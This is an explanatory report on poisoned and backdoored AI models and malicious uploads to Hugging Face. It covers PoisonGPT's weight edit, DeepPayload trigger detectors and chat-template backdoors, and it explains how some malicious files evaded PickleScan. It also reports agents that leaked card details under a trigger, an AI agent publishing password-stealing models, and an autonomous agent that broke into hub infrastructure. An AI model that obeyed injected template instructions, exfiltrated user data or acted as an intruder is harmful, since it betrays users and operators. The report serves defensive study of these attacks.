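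Scores on this benchmark do not reliably fall as a model gets worse. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) applied various editing methods to a Llama 2 model and tested it on ToxiGen and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Dozens of edits could weaken the model's safety, yet with many methods the scores improved after 100 edits. The paper suggests this happened because the edits had badly disrupted the model's knowledge.

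Mithril's narrower point still holds. A hub that screened models by their ToxiGen scores would have admitted PoisonGPT if it admitted GPT-J.

A test made of factual questions would be more relevant, but it could easily miss a single edit. Suppose a model can answer questions about a million facts and an attacker has altered one of them. An auditor who picks 1,000 facts at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the altered one, and would need to test 500,000 facts for an even chance. If the edit also spoiled the answers about 100 related facts, an auditor asking 1,000 questions would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one altered answer.

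Meng and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. In one test for damage, they asked edited models about unrelated facts, and nearly every method scored about the same as the unedited model. They judged the test insensitive because it covered a huge range of facts, while the damage tends to fall on neighbouring subjects. They built the neighbour tests in CounterFact partly for this reason.

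Finding the wrong answer would not prove tampering either, because unedited models also make mistakes. The original GPT-J preferred the false answer in 17% of the neighbour tests. An auditor who saw the name Gagarin would have to ask the original model the same question to tell a planted falsehood from an ordinary error.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses at random and doesn't know what to look for. A quiz on well-known history might include the first Moon landing, so PoisonGPT would have been fairly easy to catch. An attacker who cared about stealth would choose a more obscure subject, such as the side effects of a rarely used drug.

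An auditor could also compare Mithril's weights with EleutherAI's original, which was public in 2023. ROME changes only one matrix, so subtracting the original weights should have left zeros everywhere else. The differences in that matrix would form the rank-one pattern described above, apart from rounding.

### Detecting an edit without the original

Researchers have since found signs of editing that can be detected without a clean copy, the simplest of which is excessive confidence. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, the original GPT-2 XL gave the true answer an average probability of 0.045, while the edited model gave the inserted answer 0.87. The edits also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases a single edit ruined the model. In a newer Llama model, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59. Holmov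 and colleagues did not test GPT-J.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used the models' internal vectors and output probabilities to train a classifier that distinguishes edited facts from unedited ones. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both missed edits and false alarms, was 98.0 out of 100 on one set of facts and 90.7 on another. The classifier needed only 126 training examples. But it checks one fact at a time, so an auditor must already have thought to test the fact about the Moon. The paper left detecting whether a model has been edited at all to future work.

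Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied a problem closer to the auditor's, in which they had only the edited weights, with no clean copy and no list of suspect facts. They trained part of a model to output the inserted answer when given an edited matrix. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the output was correct 97.6% of the time, and 94.4% of the time for kinds of fact absent from its training. Applied to PoisonGPT, such a tool might have output the name Gagarin without a prompt about the Moon.

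Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits. A standard procedure splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The edit is strong enough to dominate the largest pieces. When they removed the 14 largest pieces from edited GPT-J matrices, the model returned to its original answer in 80% of cases and kept the inserted one in about 2%. On a Qwen model, the best recovery rate was 63%.

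The same procedure gives a rough test for whether a matrix has been edited. Removing progressively more of the large pieces produced an average of 2.46 distinct GPT-J continuations of ordinary text when the matrix contained an edit, compared with 1.37 when it did not. This is a difference between averages, so a hub would need a reliable rule based on it before it could screen uploads this way.

All of these results come from edits that the researchers made themselves, with methods they knew. The classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* did worse on edits by two methods that use a second network to calculate the changes, with F1 scores between 59 and 81 on GPT-J. The paper did not consider fine-tuning. PoisonGPT was difficult to detect in July 2023 because nobody had published a detector for edits. An exact repeat would be much easier to detect today if somebody checked the model for edits.

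### What the case is evidence for

The five questions have unusually clear answers here. Two named employees of a security firm altered the model's weights to draw attention to a risk and to a product. Vice's report adds some independent confirmation, since Hugging Face acknowledged the upload and the removal. Anyone could also check the model's behavior by downloading the second copy and asking it about the Moon.

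People outside the firm downloaded the model, but nobody has shown that any of them used it without knowing it was poisoned, and there is no report of harm. Huynh told Vice that the model was unlikely to be in use in any real product and that the consequences were minor. On this point, ATLAS records only that unwitting users "could have" downloaded it.

PoisonGPT therefore proves that two people with a published method and a public model could write a chosen falsehood into the weights and distribute the result on the largest model hub. It does not show that criminals or governments have done the same. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that editing is likely to attract malicious users because it is cheap, effective, stealthy and widely available, and because people can upload altered models without verification. That is a reasonable forecast.

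The case also exposed a weakness in how the hub handled names. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to EleutherAI's page. Mithril left that control intact and registered a name one letter away. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) notes that Hugging Face's typeface makes such tricks easier because characters like "1" and "l" look alike. It points to a check that PyPI, the main public library of Python software, had explored. The check counts the single-character changes between a new name and a popular one. The count is one for "EleuterAI" and "EleutherAI", so even a crude version would have flagged the upload for review.

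Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register a Hugging Face name after its owner had deleted the account. Software that still pointed to the old name could then download a stranger's model, and a spelling check would not catch this because the name would be correct.

Hugging Face's scan for malicious code did not protect against the edit. More than two years after the upload, the site still hosted the copy under Mithril Security's own name, *gpt-j-6B*, and labelled each of its three weight files "Safe". The label is correct about code, since the files import only three harmless functions, but a user might easily think it also covers the model's answers.

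### Backdoor or targeted edit?

Huynh called the alteration a "backdoor" in his email to Vice, and the word arguably fits. The model behaves normally on nearly all inputs and misbehaves on a few that the attacker selected. Ordinary benchmarks miss the change, as they would miss a trigger. One could call the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" the trigger and "Yuri Gagarin" the attacker's chosen output.

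The main objection is that this trigger is an ordinary question rather than a secret signal. An attacker can stick Gu and colleagues' yellow square on any stop sign, but Mithril's edit has no equivalent that an attacker could add to an unrelated question. Everyone who asks about the first man on the Moon gets the false answer, so PoisonGPT is better described as a targeted edit.

The distinction between targeted edits and backdoors affects how a defender should search. A hospital could check a model for targeted edits by asking it about the drugs the hospital prescribes, but those questions would not expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The two categories can also overlap. If an attacker changed what a model says about an invented person whose name nobody else would type, the name would act as a trigger and the edit would be a backdoor.

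Editing methods can also plant ordinary backdoors. *Has this Fact been Edited?* cites BadEdit, a research method that adapts knowledge editing to insert a triggered behaviour by changing a small part of the weights. Mithril could have tried something similar with GPT-J, but it built and uploaded a model with one wrong fact instead.

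## Other staged attacks in the catalog

PoisonGPT combined a change to a model's weights with an upload to a public hub. Five other ATLAS exercises cover altering a model, getting it to users, or both. DeepPayload and the poisoned chat templates are mainly about alteration, since both give a model a trigger without changing its original weights. The other three are mainly about delivery.

| Exercise | What the researchers altered | Setting |
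|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload (CS0013) | Computation graph | Copies of Android apps from Google Play |
| Poisoned chat templates (CS0064) | Chat template | The researchers' own systems, with test uploads to Hugging Face |
| Fake company accounts (CS0027) | A code payload in one model, false facts in another | Hugging Face accounts that real employees joined; a copy of Llama 2 7B |
| Reused model names (CS0065) | A code payload in replacement models | Google's and Microsoft's model catalogs |
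| Exposed container registries (CS0028) | No model in anyone's registry | Private storage left open to the internet |

### Trigger detectors in phone apps

Many phone apps contain a compiled model, a trained model converted into a compact form for the phone. Anyone who downloads the app also gets a copy of the model. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could put a backdoor in such a model without retraining it or seeing any of its training data.

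Their method adds two parts to the model's computation graph. One is a trigger detector, a small network that receives the same camera image as the original model and estimates the probability that a chosen object is in view. The other is a switch built from ordinary arithmetic, because these graphs have no "if" instruction. The switch converts the detector's estimate into a number m, which is 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. The altered model's output is then:

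m × (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (original answer)

The original answer passes through unchanged, with m at 0, unless the trigger is present, in which case m is 1 and only the attacker's answer remains. The detector has about 30,000 learned weights of its own, but MITRE still classes the attack as a change to the architecture, which is reasonable because the victim model's weights don't change.

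To train each detector, the researchers took five photographs of a trigger object and pasted them into about 13,000 ordinary pictures, varying the size, angle and brightness. They then asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, some indoors, some outdoors and some of faces. A quarter of these photographs had no trigger, and the rest showed an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask.

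| Trigger | Triggers that the detector caught | Alarms that were correct | All photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten T | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Li and colleagues report a 93.5% success rate for triggering the backdoor, but that figure includes photographs without a trigger that the detector correctly ignored. The detector caught 89.3% of the alert icons, which is a better measure. The rate was much lower for the handwritten letter, which would look less suspicious in public. An attacker could improve the odds by moving the object or changing the lighting.

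The backdoor reduced five standard image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because the detector sometimes raised a false alarm. It also added less than two milliseconds of computing time per image.

The researchers then collected 43,507 apps from Google Play, found 116 that contained models in the formats they were looking for, and ran an automated attack on a copy of each one. The attack succeeded on 54. They counted an attack as successful if the app still ran without crashing with the altered model in it, which doesn't show that the backdoor worked in all 54.

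The researchers described the trigger's effect in three apps. A traffic-sign reader misread a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign, a face-recognition app misidentified one person as another, and an app that identifies banknotes for visually impaired people misread a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. One of the 54 apps was a payment service with over 100 million downloads, but the traffic-sign reader was in the 1,000-plus download bracket and the banknote app in the 100-plus bracket.

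Of the 62 apps that resisted, 34 had protection against repackaging, such as a check that the developer had signed the app. Most of the other attacks failed because the attack software did not support a file format or type of input, so these failures are weak evidence about the apps' security. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the developers but do not describe any replies.

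The researchers did all of this on copies they had downloaded. To reach a victim, an attacker would have to persuade them to install an altered app or find another way to replace the model on their phone. MITRE lists this step with the others in the case, but words it as something that "would need to" happen.

### Triggers in chat templates

Adding a trigger to a language model is easier through its chat template, since the attacker only has to edit text. Fogel (2025) described this attack for the firm Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, in July 2025. Pillar Security later explained that a demonstration on one model could show that the attack worked there but not whether it worked more widely, so the firm joined researchers at Fujitsu for the eighteen-model study by Fogel and colleagues.

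The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The comparison with the original template matters because a request for precision might change a model's answers even without tampering.

Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% only when both the altered template and the phrase were present. Either one alone changed it by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect varied between models. The largest Llama model got almost every answer wrong, while the Qwen family still averaged 25.3% accuracy. The wrong answers were often plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly mentioned the priesthood without the trigger but answered a medical doctor with it.

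A second template told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. None did so without the trigger. With it, the average success rate was about 90% for a visible address, 81% for one hidden in a comment, and 67% for an encoded one.

MITRE's summary mentions eighteen models and four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. The researchers tried only three of the models on all four engines. Success rates in those tests stayed within 5% of the baseline on average. There is little reason to expect different results from other models, because every engine fills in the template before the model runs.

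The researchers also tested AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as clicking buttons or editing files. One agent shopped at a mock store, where the words on a checkout form triggered the attack. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three other trials that never reached the form. A coding agent, when asked to make a web application "production ready", added a link to a script the researchers controlled without telling the user.

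These demonstrations were small, and results varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with one model, 61% with another and 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the low rate to Qwen's long written reasoning, during which the model often focused on the user's request or ran out of space before acting. They do not regard it as a safety feature.

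They also write that the attack bypassed every defence they tried, which is a little too strong. In another set of tests, one defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, though nobody would want to use that defence because it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

Only the upload to Hugging Face involved a real public service, and the site's scans missed the altered templates. The researchers later removed the files and do not report whether anyone else downloaded one. Before publication, they informed Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Neither company had committed to a fix by the time the researchers wrote the paper.

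A fix is possible but not simple. An earlier flaw in one engine allowed a template to run arbitrary code on the user's computer, and the engine's developers closed it by restricting what templates could do. That restriction does not stop an altered template from inserting a sentence into a prompt, because templates normally insert text. Checking each template against the developer's original would also flag the templates that many organizations customize for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that check for a particular phrase and then insert an instruction. They say such a scanner would have caught both altered files they examined, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the logic.

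### Fake company accounts on Hugging Face

An altered model does no harm until somebody loads it, and people have little reason to load a stranger's upload. Adrian Wood, a security researcher also known as threlfall, looked for a way to get people to load one. In conference slides, he argues that machine learning engineers are valuable targets because their work gives them access to a company's most restricted data.

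In 2023, Wood registered organization accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies. Wood explained in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that anyone could create an organization under any unused name, whatever their email address. Hugging Face itself sent the invitations to join, which made them look official. Some employees found an account without being invited and asked to join. Wood admitted them and gave them permission to upload, and some created public or private repositories there.

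As the account's owner, Wood could read and replace every model the employees uploaded. According to MITRE, Wood put an open-source remote-control program into a model and uploaded it again. The model still worked normally.

It is less clear what happened next. MITRE writes that the payload runs when "any future user" loads the model, but it does not name anyone who did. According to the summary, the malware provided access to the victim's environment, and one step describes Wood searching for keys and other secrets. MITRE writes only that an attacker or the researcher "could" have sent those secrets out, stolen the company's models or looked for more models on its computers. Wood describes using such techniques in red-team work and in bug bounties, schemes in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. Some of the targets may therefore have agreed to a test, even if the employees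 who joined the account did not know about it.

This exercise also includes a change to weights. Wood used EasyEdit, a public toolkit for editing what language models have learned, to insert false facts into Meta's Llama 2 7B. The edit was targeted, like the one in PoisonGPT. MITRE mentions only an edit to the Llama model, and describes the consequences for the company with the words "If the company's models were manipulated". A quick reader might still conclude that Wood had corrupted the company's own language model, because the ATLAS record lists the edit after the steps inside the company's systems.

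Wood's main recommendation was that Hugging Face verify who is entitled to create an organization, for example by requiring an email address at the company's domain. In March 2024, several months after the exercise, Wood still recommended this and still considered fake organizations the most effective way to put malicious models in front of people.

### Reused model names

Wood had to win trust for a new account, but Unit 42 found that it could take over names people already trusted, because Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account.

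The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose customers can choose a model from a catalog and run it on rented machines. Both catalogs included models from Hugging Face. Unit 42 searched them and found several models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Google's catalog still marked some of these as verified for deployment.

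Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that had the old title and contained a code payload. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the payload connected to Unit 42's server and let the researchers run commands on the system hosting the model. A similar test worked on Azure.

The attack gave the researchers limited access. On Google's service, the payload ran in a dedicated container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the cloud. On Azure, the researchers obtained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. Unit 42 describes this as an initial access point into the customer's systems but reports no further steps in the attack. The researchers removed the payloads after showing that the method worked. A customer who deployed one of the models before then would have received the altered version,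 though Unit 42 does not mention anyone who did.

When an account is deleted, software that requests its models usually gets an error. Transferring a model to a new account is more dangerous because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so existing software keeps working. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect ends and the stranger's model takes the original's place. SC Media pointed out that this version may be less likely to arouse suspicion because nothing is interrupted.

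Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also discussed the issue with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no specific fix by either company and considers the risk unresolved. A search of public GitHub code found thousands of projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Developers can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model or keeping a checked copy in their own storage.

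The payloads in this exercise were ordinary code. An attacker could presumably use the same method to deliver a model with altered weights, but Unit 42 did not try this.

### Exposed container registries

Companies often package software in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, including any AI models. They store the images in a registry, and their servers download the latest version from there. If a company accidentally leaves its registry open to the internet, outsiders can copy the images, or replace them if the settings also allow writing.

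In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser describe a search for such registries by the security firm Trend Micro. The firm found over 8,000, about 70% of which had permissions that would let an outsider upload a tampered image. The registries contained 1,453 distinct AI models, almost half of them in ONNX format. According to MITRE, the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 images without logging in, and the models included some for recognizing faces and identity documents.

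These figures measure an opportunity for attackers. They don't show how many of the models were in registries that allowed write access, which is the number that matters most for poisoning. It also isn't clear how many of the models were in active use.

Trend Micro's researchers gained access to the models but simulated the rest of the attack. The ATLAS record describes the later steps only as possibilities. An adversary "could manipulate the weights", modify the architecture, and put the altered image back under its original name, after which the model "may misclassify inputs".

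Despite this wording, MITRE's data file uses the word "employs" to link the case to the techniques Poison AI Model and Modify AI Model Architecture, as it does for attacks that somebody carried out. Anyone who counted weight-poisoning cases by these links would include this one, although no step describes a change to a real company's model.

The date is also uncertain. MITRE places the case in September 2023, but Trend Micro, in an article about its work on the record, describes 8,000 registries as double the number observed in 2023. MITRE may have taken the date from an earlier Trend Micro survey and the figures from a later one.

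No single vendor could respond to this case, since each registry's owner is responsible for its settings. The most similar case in the catalog is the Clearview AI one, in which a researcher also entered badly protected private storage and altered nothing. MITRE labels the Clearview AI case an incident and this one an exercise.

### What a test on real infrastructure can show

Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network showed what a backdoored model would do once a customer had accepted it. For the attack to work outside a laboratory, somebody also has to deliver the model, get it past any checks and persuade a victim to load it. Whether those steps would succeed depends on companies and their habits, which no experiment on a model alone can test.

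Tests on real infrastructure can answer some of these questions, sometimes with surprising results. They showed that employees would ask to join a stranger's account, and that Google would continue to vouch for a model in its catalog after the model's author had gone. Such tests can also find defences that work, as Li and colleagues did with the 34 apps that resisted repackaging, and they give companies specific faults to repair. Google began its daily scan because of a report that someone could run code on its service, and a general paper about backdoors would probably not have had the same effect.

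A successful test is weak evidence about what criminals do. Security researchers choose targets that will make a point, while criminals want money and may make more of it by stealing passwords with an ordinary code payload than by corrupting a model's answers. We also can't use these tests to estimate how much damage a real attack would cause, because researchers designed them to prevent damage.

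Wood's edit to Llama 2 was the only change to existing weights in these five exercises, and MITRE does not report that it reached a user. The models that Wood and Unit 42 delivered through real services carried ordinary malware. An attacker could plausibly deliver edited weights the same way, as PoisonGPT did on a small scale, but this remains an inference for the company accounts and cloud catalogs.

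Staged attacks can make real ones harder to count. Wood noticed that other people's articles about malicious models included some of the payloads from this work, and suspected in 2024 that many of the "malicious" uploads on Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and red teams. This was one researcher's impression, but Wood was in a good position to judge.

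## Malicious models that security firms found on public hubs

Since 2024, security firms and academic researchers have searched Hugging Face for malicious uploads. Most of the evidence that real attackers use public models comes from their reports. Many of the uploads may have been tests, as Wood suspected.

### JFrog's hundred models

In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". The firm's scanner examined every new upload to Hugging Face several times a day. It focused on PyTorch and Keras files, two popular kinds of model that can run code when someone loads them. The post doesn't give the total number of models scanned, so readers can't calculate what share had harmful payloads.

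*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary, reports that about 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch files and the rest were Keras. Around half could hijack objects (pieces of data or code that a program is using) on the user's device. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

JFrog's main example was baller423/goober2, a PyTorch model from a new account. Its pickle file held a reverse shell that checked the operating system. On Linux or macOS, it connected to a fixed internet address and attached a command line to the connection. On Windows, it kept trying the same address until it connected, then started PowerShell.

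The IP address in goober2's payload belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for research and education. Soon after goober2 disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same payload with different addresses in models from another account, star23. One of these models had a warning on its page against downloading it. JFrog concluded that the uploaders might be researchers, but criticized them for publishing working code that connected to a real server.

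The firm also set up a honeypot, an isolated computer with fake secrets to tempt an intruder, and connected it to the attacker's server. The server accepted the connection, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. The attacker may have abandoned a test or recognized the trap.

The evidence of victims is weak. Users complained that another star23 model was dangerous, and JFrog took the complaints as a sign that these users were victims. Some may have been, but a user could also have spotted the code before loading the file.

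JFrog writes that its count of 100 malicious models excludes false positives. Later in the same post, it says that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes, and gives the example of a file that opens the calculator on a Mac. Both statements can be true if a "false positive" means a file that cannot run hidden code at all. The calculator file does run code, so a scanner is right to flag it, but few people would call it harmful. If "most" applies to the 100 models, fewer than 50 were attacks.

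JFrog's researchers uploaded a test model of their own, MustEr/m3e_biased, to show that they could get code past Hugging Face's scanner. The model's page showed no warning.

### Suspicious code and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar search more fully in *Models Are Codes*. They built a tool called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The search covered 705,991 model repositories, but 133,058 of them contained only a description and a settings file.

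MalHug takes each model file apart without running it and lists potentially dangerous functions, such as those that run system commands. It then extracts the code that the file would pass to these functions. Next, it traces whether information from a sensitive source, such as the user's login name, could reach a network connection or another place where it would do harm. MalHug also compares the code with patterns typical of malware, and experienced researchers review the results by hand.

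The first stage produced many false alarms. Of the 3,960 suspicious functions and layers in the paper's list of main findings from model files, 3,775 were uses of getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels getattr unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but Zhao and colleagues checked how the files used it and found no attacks. Another 72 items were Keras Lambda layers, which let a model's author insert a custom Python function.

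The researchers found 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle-based formats and 15 with malicious Lambda layers. That is about one for every 7,800 repositories they covered and one for every 44 suspicious items.

These numbers help explain the false alarms that Qin and colleagues got from PickleScan, which also flags files mainly because of the functions they name. Hugging Face shows a warning on a flagged file but, according to JFrog, still lets people download it. Someone who has seen the warning on several harmless models may well ignore it on a dangerous one.

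Even the 91 appear to include some tests. The researchers sorted the malicious code by behaviour, and one of their main categories was proof of concept. They say that some of the code they first flagged as malicious came from researchers' experiments and posed no direct harm, but they give no number. Ten of the malicious models came from star23, who had labelled them for research use. The paper illustrates its method with MustEr/gpt2-elite, a file from the account that JFrog's team had used for its own test.

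Other finds look like crime. Zhao and colleagues also found nine malicious scripts among the dataset-loading scripts that Hugging Face users publish. One took saved passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server. This was the clearest theft in the study, although the script came with a dataset and involved no model.

The paper reports that malicious uploads generally increased between 2022 and mid-2024. Some of that increase may come from the method, because Hugging Face removes malicious models when people report them, so older ones were more likely to be gone before the scan.

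### Look-alike names

Researchers can also search for suspicious names, such as the misspelled "EleuterAI" that Mithril used for PoisonGPT. In 2025, a team compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes. About 164 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. Among 127,011 organizations, the team found 302 with look-alike names and judged about 14 of them (4.8%) to be openly malicious.

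A similar name is weak evidence by itself, because people who publish a modified version of a popular model often keep most of its name to show where it came from. About nine in ten of the look-alike models showed no harmful characteristics.

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns that look-alike names help attackers spread malicious code to users. The attacker still has to choose what to put in the file that the name leads people to.

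### A broken file that still ran

In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two models that had got past Hugging Face's scanner. Each contained a reverse shell that connected to a fixed address. MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as CS0031.

PickleScan probably missed these files for two reasons. First, they were compressed with 7z instead of ZIP, PyTorch's usual format, and PickleScan did not flag what was inside. Second, the pickle files were broken. Python carries out a pickle's instructions one at a time, whereas PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. The attacker had put the reverse shell at the beginning, shortly before the data became invalid, so Python would start the reverse shell and then stop with an error. PickleScan would reach the same error and give no warning.

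ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file. The researchers made a valid pickle that wrote a line of text to the disk, and PickleScan flagged it. When they inserted a single byte just before the instruction that ends the file, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous functions. Loading the file also produced an error, but only after it had written the text.

The firm reported the two models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. It also changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken files. This fixed one weakness, but PickleScan's method has others. It looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, had found unlisted functions that could also run code.

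ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a proof of concept for a new method than an attempt to catch victims. Neither model used the common tactic of imitating a popular model to attract downloads. The use of 7z also suggests a proof of concept, because PyTorch's usual loading function cannot open such a file. A person who tried to load the model normally would presumably have got an error without opening a reverse shell. The firm reports no victims.

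One of the models was called glockr1/ballr7, which resembles the "baller" names that JFrog found in 2024. Zhao and colleagues had already suggested a link between baller423 and star23, whose payloads were nearly the same. The 2025 name is weaker evidence of a link, but several reports may describe the work of the same few people. CS0031 is good evidence that the hub's scanner had a flaw, but much weaker evidence that criminals were using that flaw.

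### The fake privacy filter

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case with much stronger signs of crime. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter. An account named Open-OSS published a repository with the same name and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to download the repository and run one of two scripts.

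The main script, loader.py, began with decoy code that printed fake training results. It then called a function whose name suggested a routine integrity check, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change it without touching the repository, and a scanner could examine every file in the repository without finding the final program.

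On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the next file, and ran a password stealer. The stealer collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. HiddenLayer ran it in an isolated environment and saw it send data to an outside server. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

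The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns: a first name, a surname and three digits, or an adjective, a noun and four digits.

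That is strong evidence that most of the likes were fake. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown for the downloads, but somebody who faked likes to look popular had the same reason to fake downloads. The figure of 244,000 is therefore a very poor measure of how many people were affected. A download alone also could not cause an infection, because the user had to run a script on a Windows computer. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran it to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it, but it identifies no victims.

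There is little doubt that the intent was malicious, since a researcher testing a scanner would not need a working password stealer or hundreds of fake likes. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account, anthfu, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same web address. One of the servers had distributed a program tied to an earlier attack on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. HiddenLayer thinks the campaigns may be linked. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its rules, and removed it.

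### Finds in the autumn of 2026

The case closest to a backdoored language model came in November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models from two accounts, all in GGUF format.

Three of the models, from an account called timdedid, had an altered chat template. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the trigger was "What is", which begins so many questions that the template would add the instruction constantly. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of attack earlier in the year, and in July MITRE still graded it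 as Demonstrated. The models found in November would seem to meet MITRE's definition of Realized if the account belonged to a real attacker.

The other account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows remote-control program appended to the end of the file. Loading software reads only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so the models worked normally and the program stayed inactive. On 26 November, the account changed the chat templates to instruct the models to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the program from the model file and start it.

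Mir2k also tried to evade scanners. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognize a program. Hiding a program this way would fail with safetensors, because its loader rejects files that contain extra data. However, an altered template can accompany a model in either format.

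The word "Victims" in Düzgün's title overstates the evidence. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup attributes 1,946 downloads to the Mir2k models and 482 to the others. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November. Anyone who downloaded one before the 26th got the hidden program but no template that would prompt them to run it. Later downloaders still had to run the command themselves, and the timdedid models needed an agent with permission to use a command line. The number of infections is unknown. It was probably far below 2,428 on Hugging Face, but a copy of one model was also available on another site, Ollama.

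Two days before that scan, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the first fake model, which claimed to be a version of Meta's Llama. Its settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python scripts. If the user had enabled trust_remote_code, the scripts would run before the software read any weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day.

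Another fake was a popular copy of the language model Qwen2 that contained no neural network. According to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, the firm Pluto Security found this and many other such copies, which used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker.

Some reports of malware on Hugging Face involve no model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used the site to store malware and stolen data. In December, *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages that normally host small applications, to advertise fake video game cheats. Counting each of these Spaces as an attack on Hugging Face would add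 thousands of cases that involve no altered model.

An intruder who broke into the hub itself could do more damage than any of these uploaders, because they might be able to alter models that people already trust. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the intruding system reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

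### Did anyone examine the weights?

Some of these files, such as the fake Qwen2 model and the AI agent's second upload, had no weights that could hold a backdoor. The two pickles in the ReversingLabs case broke off soon after the reverse shell code, so they could not have loaded as working models.

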